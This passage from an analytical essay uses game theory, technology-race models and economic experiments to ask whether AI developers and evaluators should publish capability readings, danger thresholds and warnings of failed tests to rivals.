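Angeletos and Pavan also consider cases where people would do the wrong thing even if they knew everything. Better information, whether public or private, can then reduce welfare because it moves people closer to the choice they would make if fully informed. This is the most worrying possibility for published readings, because if perfectly informed companies would still race, uncertainty may be part of what holds them back, and a more accurate reading removes it.

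### Telling some developers and not others

An authority with a weak signal can share it with some people instead of publishing it to everyone or withholding it. *Optimal Degree of Public Information Dissemination* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2008) distinguishes a message's precision from its publicity, the share of people who receive it. It finds that the message should always be as precise as possible but should sometimes reach only part of the audience. Recipients make better decisions, and they overreact less because they know that many others haven't seen it.

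In Morris and Shin's model, the best share of people to tell is (α + β)/(3rβ), or everyone if that exceeds 1. The table applies this formula to the earlier example, where r is 0.75 and β is 16.

| Precision of the message (α) | Loss if nobody hears it | Loss if everyone hears it | Best share to tell | Loss at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 0.0800 | 47% | 0.0612 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 | 50% | 0.0599 |
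| 8 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 67% | 0.0521 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0425 | 89% | 0.0417 |
| 32 | 0.0625 | 0.0255 | everyone | 0.0255 |

For the least precise message, telling about half the developers is much better than telling all of them but barely better than telling none. Partial disclosure helps most in the middle of the table, where it cuts the loss by about a sixth compared with telling everyone or no one. Once the message is at least twice as precise as private information, everyone should hear it, however much developers want to match each other.

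In *Can central banks talk too much*, Cornand and Heinemann list ways to limit an audience, such as giving a speech without publishing the text, briefing a few banks or releasing figures at irregular times. Ambiguous wording is a poor substitute because it works only if some readers have the background to decode it and the rest can't use it. Otherwise, everyone gets the same imprecise message. They also concede that a central bank in a democracy is accountable to the public and cannot keep its most important information from part of the public.

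Leaks may be less of a problem than they seem. In simulations, Cornand and Heinemann found that no recipient would want to pass the message on to everyone, because doing so would give away an advantage. The small number of leading AI developers is a harder problem. Telling two thirds of them might mean telling four companies and leaving out two, and which two are left out could matter more than the percentage.

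Confidential disclosure to a regulator does not add to the overreaction, because a regulator isn't trying to match anyone. But it can improve developers' decisions only if the regulator acts on what it learns, so the case for it has to rest on enforcement and accountability.

### Pass or fail

An authority can also give everyone partial information. *Bayesian Persuasion in Coordination Games* (Goldstein and Huang, 2016) studies a policymaker who commits to abandoning a regime if its underlying strength is below a set level. When people see that the regime has not been abandoned, they conclude that it is stronger than they feared and become less likely to attack.

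The earlier game of racing and restraint shows how much partial disclosure can achieve. Suppose racing has a cost of 0.5, private signals have precision 16, and θ is the strength of restraint. With no announcement, the collapse point is 0.5, and publishing θ exactly would bring back the self-fulfilling outcomes. But if the authority announces only whether θ is above 0.13, and everyone believes it, then nobody races when the announcement is that θ is above 0.13.

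After a pass, no developer can think restraint is bound to fail whatever the others do, so the chain of reasoning that spreads racing upwards cannot start, but the one that spreads restraint downwards still can. An exact public figure between 0 and 1 prevents both from starting.

Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, prove a more general version for an authority that plans for the worst response to its announcement. The best policy lets everyone predict what the others will do without revealing exactly how strong the regime is. Announcing only a pass or fail is enough if people who start out more optimistic than others remain so after any announcement. If extra detail could change who is more optimistic, publishing more may protect weaker regimes.

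For capability thresholds, this is an argument for publishing whether a model has crossed the line and withholding the full score. The argument is seriously limited because Goldstein and Huang's policymaker abandons every regime below its cutoff, whereas restraint matters most when an AI model fails a danger test. Test results also measure a model's abilities, which are only indirect evidence of whether rivals will hold back. The authority must commit to its rule before it sees the result, and such a commitment is hard to believe from a company testing its own product. Publishing only whether a model crossed the line makes gaming easier, because a model just under the line looks the same as one far below it. Outside evaluators who see the full scores could catch this without the scores becoming public.

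Partial disclosure can also take the form of an early warning. In *Panics and Early Warnings*, Basak and Zhou (2022) model people who choose when to attack and lose something by waiting. They find that a promise to warn everyone promptly of an impending crisis can eliminate panic, because each person does best to wait for the warning and then follow it. An evaluator might similarly promise to warn developers if restraint is about to collapse, so that the absence of a warning would reassure them. The evaluator would have to detect the danger early enough for waiting to be safe.

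Publishing full scores can also remove a chance to share risk. People can insure one another against a fire only before they know whose house will burn. Economists call the loss of such opportunities through disclosure the Hirshleifer effect. Goldstein and Leitner (2018), in *Stress tests and information disclosure*, weigh this effect against the need for some disclosure to keep a market working. Depending on conditions, the best policy may be full disclosure, none, a single cut-off or something more complicated. In a 2015 version, they found that a regulator should disclose nothing in normal times and part of what it knows in bad times. AI developers might likewise agree to help whichever of them falls behind by pausing, as long as none knows which it will be. Publishing a ranking of their unreleased models would make that agreement much harder to reach.

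### When tightening a rule is itself news

So far the authority has chosen only what to announce, but people also draw conclusions from the rules it sets. A central bank that raises interest rates to defend its currency makes speculation more expensive, but also shows that it is worried. In *Signaling in a Global Game*, Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan (2006) add this kind of policy choice to the regime-change model and find that it makes several self-fulfilling outcomes possible again, even when private information alone would allow only one.

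Suppose an authority knows θ and can raise the cost of racing from 0.5 to 0.9, at a cost to itself of 0.08, and that private signals are never wrong by more than 0.2. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) gives formulas for a case like this. With these numbers, there is an equilibrium in which the authority acts only when θ is between 0.08 and about 0.42. Below that range, saving restraint isn't worth the cost to the authority, and above it, few enough developers race that the authority can tolerate them. Everyone can therefore infer from its action that restraint is neither very weak nor very strong. Developers respond by holding back, and restraint collapses only when θ is below 0.08.

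In another equilibrium with the same facts and powers, developers would ignore the increase, so the authority never makes it, and restraint collapses at any θ up to 0.5. Angeletos and colleagues call this a policy trap, because the policy works only if people expect it to. Lukyanov warns that a drastic measure can look like a "signal of fear" and invite a larger attack. When private information is precise, a more aggressive intervention leaves policymakers no better off, whether they are weak or strong. When it is imprecise, such an intervention hurts weak policymakers and helps strong ones, because people are then less alarmed when a policymaker does nothing.

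A company that suddenly lowers its weapons threshold or tightens its security invites the same kind of guesswork. Rivals may conclude that it has seen something alarming in an unreleased model, or that it is further ahead than they thought. If they are right, the company has revealed a reading it meant to keep private. It would reveal less by revising thresholds on fixed dates, or by leaving revisions to people who haven't seen the latest results. Either method would be slow in an emergency, so the company would still need the power to tighten a rule at once and should expect others to notice when it does. Regulators face this problem even if they never publish a reading. If a regulator orders extra security a week after a confidential briefing, other developers can guess what the briefing contained.

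## What models of technology races say about revealing information

The coordination games described so far assume that a developer does best to hold back if everyone else does. Two small tables show why this matters. The first number in each cell is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's. This one is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
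| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Swapping the 3s and the 5s turns the first table into one:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, developer A does better by racing whatever developer B does. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, racing beats holding back by 1 + p, so A expects to gain more from racing as B's restraint becomes more likely. In the stag hunt, A should hold back once p exceeds one third. A believable public assurance can therefore move both developers from racing to restraint in the stag hunt but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where restraint requires a change in the payoffs, such as a fine or the threat of later retaliation.

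### Which game developers are in

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off with restraint. This is close to a definition, so the argument depends on whether developers actually face those payoffs. The main reason to think they do is that a developer keeps much of the profit from going faster but bears only part of the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this. In the model, three racing labs get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months, while under a common rule it would take 69 months. One lab's restraint doesn't slow the others, because each still gains as much from speeding up.

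The case for treating the race as a stag hunt is that winning may not be worth the risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for countries to race to build superintelligence, that it would be militarily decisive and that states want to survive, also imply that the race could lead to great-power war or loss of control. A state that believed this would want to stop if it could trust its rival to stop.

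In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. These statements fit both games because, in both tables, every company prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing. The games differ in whether a company would secretly carry on once the others had stopped. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach, which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma, since companies in a stag hunt would largely keep an agreement without enforcement.

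The answer may depend on how dangerous the technology is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could permanently end both firms' profits. If the risk is low relative to the profits, each firm continues whatever the other does, but if the risk is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for two states that must either pause or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both race if they think losing control would do little harm, and both pause out of self-interest if they think it would do a great deal. Between these extremes, the result can be a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or the leader can pause while the laggard tries to overtake it. Mutual racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level.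 The all-or-nothing choice and the 15% figure are assumptions, and a state that could slow down slightly might behave differently.

Publishing evidence of danger could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt if it convinced all AI developers that a catastrophe was more likely, or would be worse, than they had thought. But if the evidence also showed that two developers were nearly level, it would push them back towards racing. In the winner-takes-all race modelled in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a real but limited disaster has little effect unless it leads to liability rules or some other change in payoffs. It can also speed up the race if each side trusts its own system more than its rival's.

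### How knowing a rival's progress can raise risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of information in an AI race. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

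Suppose first that no team knows any capability, even its own. Every team then chooses the same safety s and has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, which adds εse/μ to its expected payoff. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if that team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value exceeds 1, teams take every precaution.

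If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters, and the leader chooses safety Δ/e. If it chose any more safety, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

Suppose two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2 have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2. With no information, both take every precaution. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses safety of 0.75, which leaves a 25% chance of disaster. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows its rival could score 1.2 by taking no precautions, so it chooses safety of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. But if the second team's capability were 0.4, publishing it would remove the danger, because the leader could take every precaution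 and still win.

The table gives the average risk of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities, from the formulas in the paper.

| Capability range μ | Enmity e | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, so the overall risk is low, but public information is relatively worse than private information. With private information, the winner takes risks only if both teams are weak, whereas with public information it takes risks if the teams are close, which is much more likely. In the last row, where cutting corners helps a lot and the teams are less hostile, public information is safer than private information, though ignorance is still safest.

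Companies that test their own models already know something about them, so the useful comparison is between private and public information. The result in the first two rows depends on the strong assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that teams choose their level of safety once, without any agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

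### How much luck there is in the race

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In their version, with two states, the chance that state i wins is

e^(mkᵢ)/(e^(mkᵢ) + e^(mkⱼ))

where kᵢ and kⱼ are the two states' scores, e is the mathematical constant rather than enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If a state leads by 0.1, it wins about 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns into the one in *Racing to the Precipice*.

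When luck helps decide the race, public information can reduce risk instead of increasing it. With capabilities between 0 and 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improves a state's chances so little that even close rivals mostly avoid it. States that are far apart still benefit from learning how far apart they are, because the state that is behind no longer fears that it might need a desperate effort. In both models, close rivals are the most dangerous, enmity adds to the risk, and knowing nothing is at least as safe as private information. The models differ on whether publicity usually does harm.

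Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with historical cases. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about mass-producing missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles while the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public information might have prevented much of this. In the space race, by contrast, the public launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was just behind, and it hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later. These cases are weak evidence for the model because they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile case also involved a boast that nobody could check, so it supports verified readings more than public ones in general.

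It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, m, to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new frontier models are. But a company slightly behind can still sell its models, so a small lead may be worth less than in a military race. A published measurement could also make the race more decisive by helping rivals predict what extra investment will achieve. The loss curves released in 2026, which track how well models predict text, might have done this. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that states race more when they are certain that superintelligence is possible. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single theoretical model, including their own.

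### What a warning tells a rival

A company can't easily publish evidence of a danger without also revealing its progress. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove its AI has a dangerous capability without revealing anything else. Publishing the proof lets defenders act, for example by fixing vulnerable software. It also makes rushing less attractive to a rival, who learns that the danger is real, but makes catching up more urgent because the rival learns that the lab is probably advanced.

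In Ding's numerical example, 70% of labs that find a dangerous capability are advanced, and the rival will speed up only if it thinks the lab is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If labs had to publish every such finding, the rival would always speed up. When publishing is voluntary, only 18% of advanced labs publish, compared with 28% of the others, because advanced labs have more to lose. The share of published findings that come from advanced labs therefore falls to 60%, and the rival speeds up after 61% of all published findings.

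Rewarding labs for warning the public produces more warnings but also stronger reactions to them. With a large enough reward, the rival speeds up every time, and the risk of an accident is higher than if nobody could publish. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works much better. The share of public warnings that make the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%, and warnings reduce accidents more than six times as much. If rivals reacted more strongly than that, advanced labs would send all their warnings confidentially, and a public warning would no longer signal progress.

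The percentages are illustrative, and the model assumes that the rival can still catch up. If the lead were too large, news of it would discourage the rival instead. There is some evidence that labs respond to news of progress. Ding notes that OpenAI reported launching an effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But those rumours concerned a mathematical breakthrough, and a company might react more cautiously to evidence of danger.

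Publishing the research itself could instead slow the race. In Gan's model, if all labs immediately publish their capability findings, none can get ahead, so they slow to the pace they would choose together. Publishing a test result does much less to slow them, since it reveals a lead without removing it. But publishing the methods behind a dangerous capability would also make those methods available to people who might misuse them.

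A rival may also suspect that a warning is a trick to slow it down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) studies two labs that each have a private warning system. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. One result is a hysteresis trap, in which the labs keep behaving as before even after conditions have changed. Each lab sets a very high threshold of risk for acting, because it could lose its place in the race by acting alone. The labs then fail to act together even when the warnings are compelling. Publishing the two thresholds might help the labs lower them together, but a lab could also use its rival's high threshold to justify its own.

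The other result is that a lab can undermine trust by selecting evidence that makes the danger look worse. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% of the time if it is safe. One alarm raises the probability of danger to 67%. But if the rival suspects that the lab ran five independent tests and reported only one that raised an alarm, the same alarm raises the probability to 38%. An honest lab has the same problem unless it can prove that it has shown all its results.

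A warning is most credible to a rival lab that can almost verify the evidence itself. But a lab that can almost repeat a dangerous result is probably close behind, and close rivals are the most likely to cut corners when they learn their position in the race. An outside evaluator with access to both labs could verify the warning without this problem, as long as both labs trusted the evaluator.

### Coordinated pausing

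Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, propose telling rivals about a failed test so that everyone stops together. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and similar models, doesn't release them, and doesn't publish related research. Other developers are told about the failure and pause work on similar models too. Researchers then study the capability and add safeguards, and work resumes only once it meets set safety thresholds.

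The developer could tell the others directly, have a third party such as a shared auditor tell them, or announce the failure publicly. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, in which developers pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement, contract with a single auditor, or face a legal requirement. They want a very high threshold because pausing is so disruptive, but they leave open where to set it and which models count as similar. They also see antitrust law as a serious obstacle, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

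The voluntary version would work in a stag hunt if every developer knew that the others had received the notice and would act on it. In a prisoner's dilemma, giving notice could be worse than staying silent. Rivals would learn from it that the leader has reached something important and has stopped, which is the best time to overtake it. In Ding's model, the leader would foresee this and often keep the failed test to itself.

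Under a binding version, rivals with similar models have to pause too, so a developer loses much less by admitting a failure. But a competitor whose model is too weak to count as similar can keep working and catch up, so the leader's willingness to take part could depend on how similarity is defined. A shared auditor could verify the failure and order the pause without circulating the detailed results, although with only a few leading companies, the others might still guess which one had failed.

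Developers also need to know whether their rivals have stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, if firms learn this slowly enough, both may race until disaster, because a firm that stops gets no timely response. Learning faster makes stopping more worthwhile, but it also lets a firm keep working until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. So when the firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can break an early mutual stop before still better monitoring restores it. In *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes this work as a case for sharing and verifying information, as in nuclear arms control. That seems right for a system that detects violations quickly, but an incomplete one might do harm.

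*Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds that companies can hide progress in models they use only internally. When the danger is moderate, two firms can keep to a safe pace only if new models become visible soon enough, because a long delay lets one of them build a large lead before the other can respond. The length of the delay doesn't change the outcome when the danger is high, since the firms can keep to a safe pace regardless, or when it is low, since they can't. Monitoring internal work therefore matters most when the danger is moderate.

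### Lines and readings can have opposite effects

Although publishing a reading can make a race more dangerous, publishing a line that everyone must respect can make it safer and even change the reading's effect. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include a safety rule, but one is easy to add. Suppose both teams must choose safety of at least 0.5 and each can be sure the other will comply, with enmity at 1 and μ at 2, as before.

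In the earlier example with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, the second team can now score at most 0.7. The leader can choose safety of 0.8 and still win, so the chance of disaster when capabilities are public falls from 70% to 20%. Averaged over all pairs of capabilities, the risks are:

| Rule | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 33% | 42% |
| Minimum safety of 0.5 for both | 22% | 11% |

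Publishing capabilities makes a disaster more likely without the rule, but halves the risk when the rule is in place. Under the rule, a leader that sees a rival close behind can no longer abandon most of its precautions, while one that sees a comfortable lead can take all of them. The rule doesn't always make publication the safer choice. When μ is 10, it reduces the risk with public information from 9.7% to 2.5%, but the risk with private information is only 0.9%.

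The rule also has to bind both teams. If only the leader in the example had to keep its safety at 0.5 or above, it could score no more than 1.0. The other team would then win with safety of just under 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be slightly above 80%, which is worse than with no rule. This is an argument for commitments that depend on what competitors do, although a company needs information about its rivals to apply one, and that information can also start a race.

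## What controlled experiments found

In the models described so far, developers reason without error, even about what their rivals know. Economists have tested similar models by having people, mostly students, play them as games for money. Public information rarely made behaviour harder to predict, and people gave it less extra weight than the theory predicts. Other experiments suggest that groups cooperate far better when they know exactly where a danger begins, and that voters think less of a leader who breaks a public promise.

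### Public information in an attack game

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, had 345 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona play a version of the currency game in groups of 15. Each student repeatedly chose between a safe option, which paid 20 or 50 points, and a risky one, which stood for attacking the currency. The risky option paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90. A higher Y meant a weaker currency, so an attack paid more and needed fewer people. In most sessions, an attack needed ten people when Y was 40 and five when Y was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y, while in the other 12 each student saw only a private number within 10 points of Y.

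When everyone sees Y, the theory allows many self-fulfilling outcomes. With a safe payoff of 20, a group could settle on any threshold from 20 to 76 and attack when Y was above it, and an outsider couldn't say which threshold it would be. Groups of first-time players settled on thresholds between about 33 and 48, and these varied from group to group about as much as they did with private information. Within a session, attacks usually sometimes worked and sometimes failed in a narrow band of Y values. The band was about 2.6 points wide with public information and 3.7 points with private information, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), concludes that outcomes were about equally predictable in both conditions.

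Public information made successful attacks slightly more common. Groups that saw Y began attacking at values about 2.5 points lower, which raised the overall chance of a successful attack by about three percentage points. Payoffs had a larger effect, and in most sessions groups began attacking at values 10 to 12 points higher when the safe payoff rose from 20 to 50. That was a large change in the rules, but the result suggests that a penalty for racing could easily outweigh any effect of publishing readings.

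In this experiment, the public number was exact and the private ones weren't, so the comparison can't separate the effect of publicity from that of accuracy. Cornand (2004), in *Speculative Attack and Informational Structure*, made all the signals equally noisy. Groups of 15 students in Lyon received either one public and one private signal or two public signals, with six sessions of each kind.

Attacks were more common with two public signals. With a safe payoff of 20, they began to succeed at a Y of about 36, compared with 41 for groups that had one signal of each kind. Attacks were also harder to predict, with an uncertain band 6.3 points wide instead of 3.5. With a safe payoff of 50, the band was 15.2 points wide instead of 7.7. Cornand's explanation is that people can coordinate on a single public number, but with two they don't know which one others will follow. If that is right, rivals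 could be less predictable when two evaluators publish different readings of the same AI model than when they publish one agreed figure. But the difference in width was barely significant, and the order in which groups faced the two safe payoffs affected their attacks more than the information did.

Cheung and Friedman (2008), in *Speculative Attacks*, let people attack a currency at any moment instead of all at once. Attacks succeeded in 233 of 344 possible cases. They succeeded more often when everyone could see either the currency's strength or how much others were already betting against it, and more often still when one speculator was larger than the rest. This fits the models in which a large speculator emboldens small ones and visible behaviour acts as a public signal.

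### When better information builds trust

In these games, a successful attack was good for the players and bad only for an imaginary central bank, and public information helped the players get what they wanted. Heinemann and colleagues expect it to promote stability where the players gain from stability, as when all of a firm's lenders would do better leaving their money in. Public information might therefore strengthen restraint among AI developers if they are in a stag hunt.

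An experiment on pairs of players supports this. In *Sentiments, strategic uncertainty, and information structures in coordination games*, Szkup and Trevino gave 202 New York University students a choice between opting out, which paid nothing, and joining a shared project, which cost 18 points. The project usually paid off only if both partners joined, and its value varied from round to round. Each student saw a private estimate of the value, and the estimates were more accurate in some groups than in others. The cut-off in the table is the estimate above which students joined, so a lower cut-off means more cooperation.

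| Typical error in the estimate | Predicted cut-off | Observed cut-off | Predicted average payoff | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | anything from 18 to 100 | 22 | | |
| 1 | 35 | 28 | 23.6 | 34.5 |
| 10 | 28 | 40 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| 20 | 19 | 36 | 31.4 | 29.7 |

With these payoffs, the theory predicts less cooperation as the estimates become more accurate, but students with the most accurate estimates cooperated more than the others. When both partners knew the exact value, over three quarters of students joined whenever it exceeded the cost, which is the best policy for the pair.

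Szkup and Trevino then asked other students what they expected their partners to do. Students with accurate estimates were too optimistic about their partners, and those with poor estimates were too pessimistic. Their confidence about the facts seems to have affected their confidence about one another. If developers do the same, a vague warning about a new model could damage trust even when the facts favour restraint, and a clear reading could build trust that the facts don't justify.

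The experiment varied the accuracy of private information, so it provides little evidence about publicity. The students also kept the same partner for 50 rounds, which might have encouraged trust, but changing partners every round produced similar results when the estimates were accurate.

### How much extra weight people give to public news

Morris and Shin's argument that a public announcement can do harm depends on people giving it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, measured this extra weight with 288 people in Strasbourg. A computer drew a hidden number, then gave each pair of players one public signal about it and each player one private signal, all equally accurate. Each player then chose a number and lost points for its distance from the hidden number, from their partner's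 choice, or both. As before, r is the weight on matching the partner.

A player who cares only about the hidden number should give the two signals equal weight. One who also wants to match should give the public signal a weight of 1/(2 − r). The table compares these weights with average behaviour in the later rounds. The last column shows results from a second set of sessions, which used a different order of games.

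| Weight on matching (r) | Predicted weight on the public signal | Observed weight | Observed weight, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.52 | not tested |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

When r was 0.5, the theory predicted that players would add 0.17 to the weight of the public signal. They added 0.06 in the main sessions and 0.04 in the others, about a fifth to a third of the predicted amount. They didn't get closer to the prediction with practice. When r was 0.25, they behaved hardly any differently from players with no reason to match each other.

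Cornand and Heinemann attribute much of this to people's limited reasoning about one another. Most people seem to stop after a step or two of guessing what others will guess. When asked directly, players also underestimated how much the public signal revealed about their partner's beliefs.

This matters for the earlier example, in which a weak public signal raised the loss to society from 0.0625 to 0.08. Suppose each developer assumes the others weight the two signals by accuracy, and responds to that. It then gives the public signal about 10% of the weight instead of 20%, and the loss is 0.061, slightly lower than without the public signal. Cornand and Heinemann show that with this kind of limited reasoning, a more accurate public signal always helps in Morris and Shin's model, and that it is best to tell everyone whenever the public signal is more accurate than private ones. The case for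 keeping a reading from some developers because all of them would overreact to it is therefore weaker than the theory alone suggests.

Private information can also make it harder for people to match each other's choices. When only matching mattered, the best plan was to copy the public signal and ignore the private one. Pairs that saw only a public signal earned an average of 92 points out of 100. Pairs at a similar stage of other sessions, who also saw private signals, earned 77 because they kept giving some weight to numbers their partners couldn't see. More experienced pairs with both kinds of signal earned 88. Similarly, developers adopting a common measurement method might do better with one published standard than with a published standard plus separate private advice.

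Szkup and Trevino (2025), in *Biases in Information Choice and its Use*, also find that people overused private information when playing with others, but not when deciding alone. Participants persistently acquired more information than was worthwhile. This gives some reason to doubt that developers would cut back their own tests once an evaluator published a verdict, though the experiment didn't test that directly.

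### How a sharp danger line changes the game

The experiments closest to a red line come from research on climate change. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues devised a game in which a group must raise enough money to prevent a disaster. As *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes it, six people each start with €40 and can give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group raises €120, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise they all lose it with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%.

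At a 90% risk, reaching the target is worthwhile, because a player who gives €20 keeps €20, while a player in a group that gives nothing can expect to keep only €4. Yet only about half of the groups reached the target at that level of risk, and most groups failed across all risk levels. Everyone knew exactly how much their group had to raise, so knowing a threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation.

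Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how people act when they don't know where a threshold is. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into 40 groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, students proposed a group target and pledged an individual amount, but neither was binding.

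In half of the groups, the students knew that 150 chips would prevent the disaster. In the other half, they knew only that the required number was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. A computerised wheel chose it after they had contributed. Some groups also didn't know the exact loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20. The table gives group averages, and the pledges are totals for all ten members.

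| What was uncertain | Proposed target | Total pledged | Total contributed | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| position of the line | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Groups that were uncertain about the threshold for disaster proposed and pledged more than the other groups but contributed about half as much. Sixteen of these 20 groups contributed so little that disaster was certain, and the other four still faced a risk of at least 80%. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference.

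The prices of the chips explain why. When the line is at 150 and everybody else gives 15 chips, a student who gives one chip fewer saves €1 and loses €15. Nobody gains by giving less, so the students only have to agree on who gives what, as in a stag hunt. When the line could be anywhere from 100 to 200, an expensive chip lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point. A student who gives one pays €1 and gets back about €0.20, including the ordinary €0.05 return, even though the chip is worth €2 to the group. Each student therefore does better by leaving the expensive chips to others, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

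An agreement can enforce itself when the threshold is known. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the benefit of staying clear of the threshold is very high. Students were also more likely to keep their pledges when they knew the threshold, with 98% contributing at least as much as they had pledged. When only the threshold's position was uncertain, 82% gave less than they had pledged, and 75% did so when the size of the loss was uncertain too.

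Making a line somewhat clearer may not be enough to produce cooperation. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predict a sharp divide, with cooperation succeeding if uncertainty is small and failing if it is large. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction. With the payoffs above, the divide would come when the range of possible lines was about 16 chips wide. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would therefore achieve little, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 could make cooperation succeed.

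AI developers are much less certain than the students were. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) points out that the earlier threshold experiments gave people exact probabilities. Nobody has these for the level at which an AI capability becomes catastrophic. The paper also cites experiments on shared resources in which the less sure people were of a resource's size, the more they overestimated it and took too much. Developers could overestimate their distance from danger in the same way.

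These experiments concern where a danger begins, which is different from where a company sets its threshold. A developer that publishes a weapons threshold tells its rivals what it will treat as dangerous, but the actual danger may begin somewhat above or below that threshold. Rivals know this, so they have no reason to fear the threshold as the students feared the 150th chip. Publishing evidence about where the danger begins could help in the way the experiment suggests, but only if the evidence were very good.

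A rule can work like a natural danger line if crossing it brings a large and certain penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that didn't join. For AI, the penalty would have to apply to every leading developer, and each would need to know exactly where the line was. This is a strong reason to publish a line backed by a penalty, but a much weaker reason to publish one that a company enforces only on itself.

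### Whether the public punishes a broken promise

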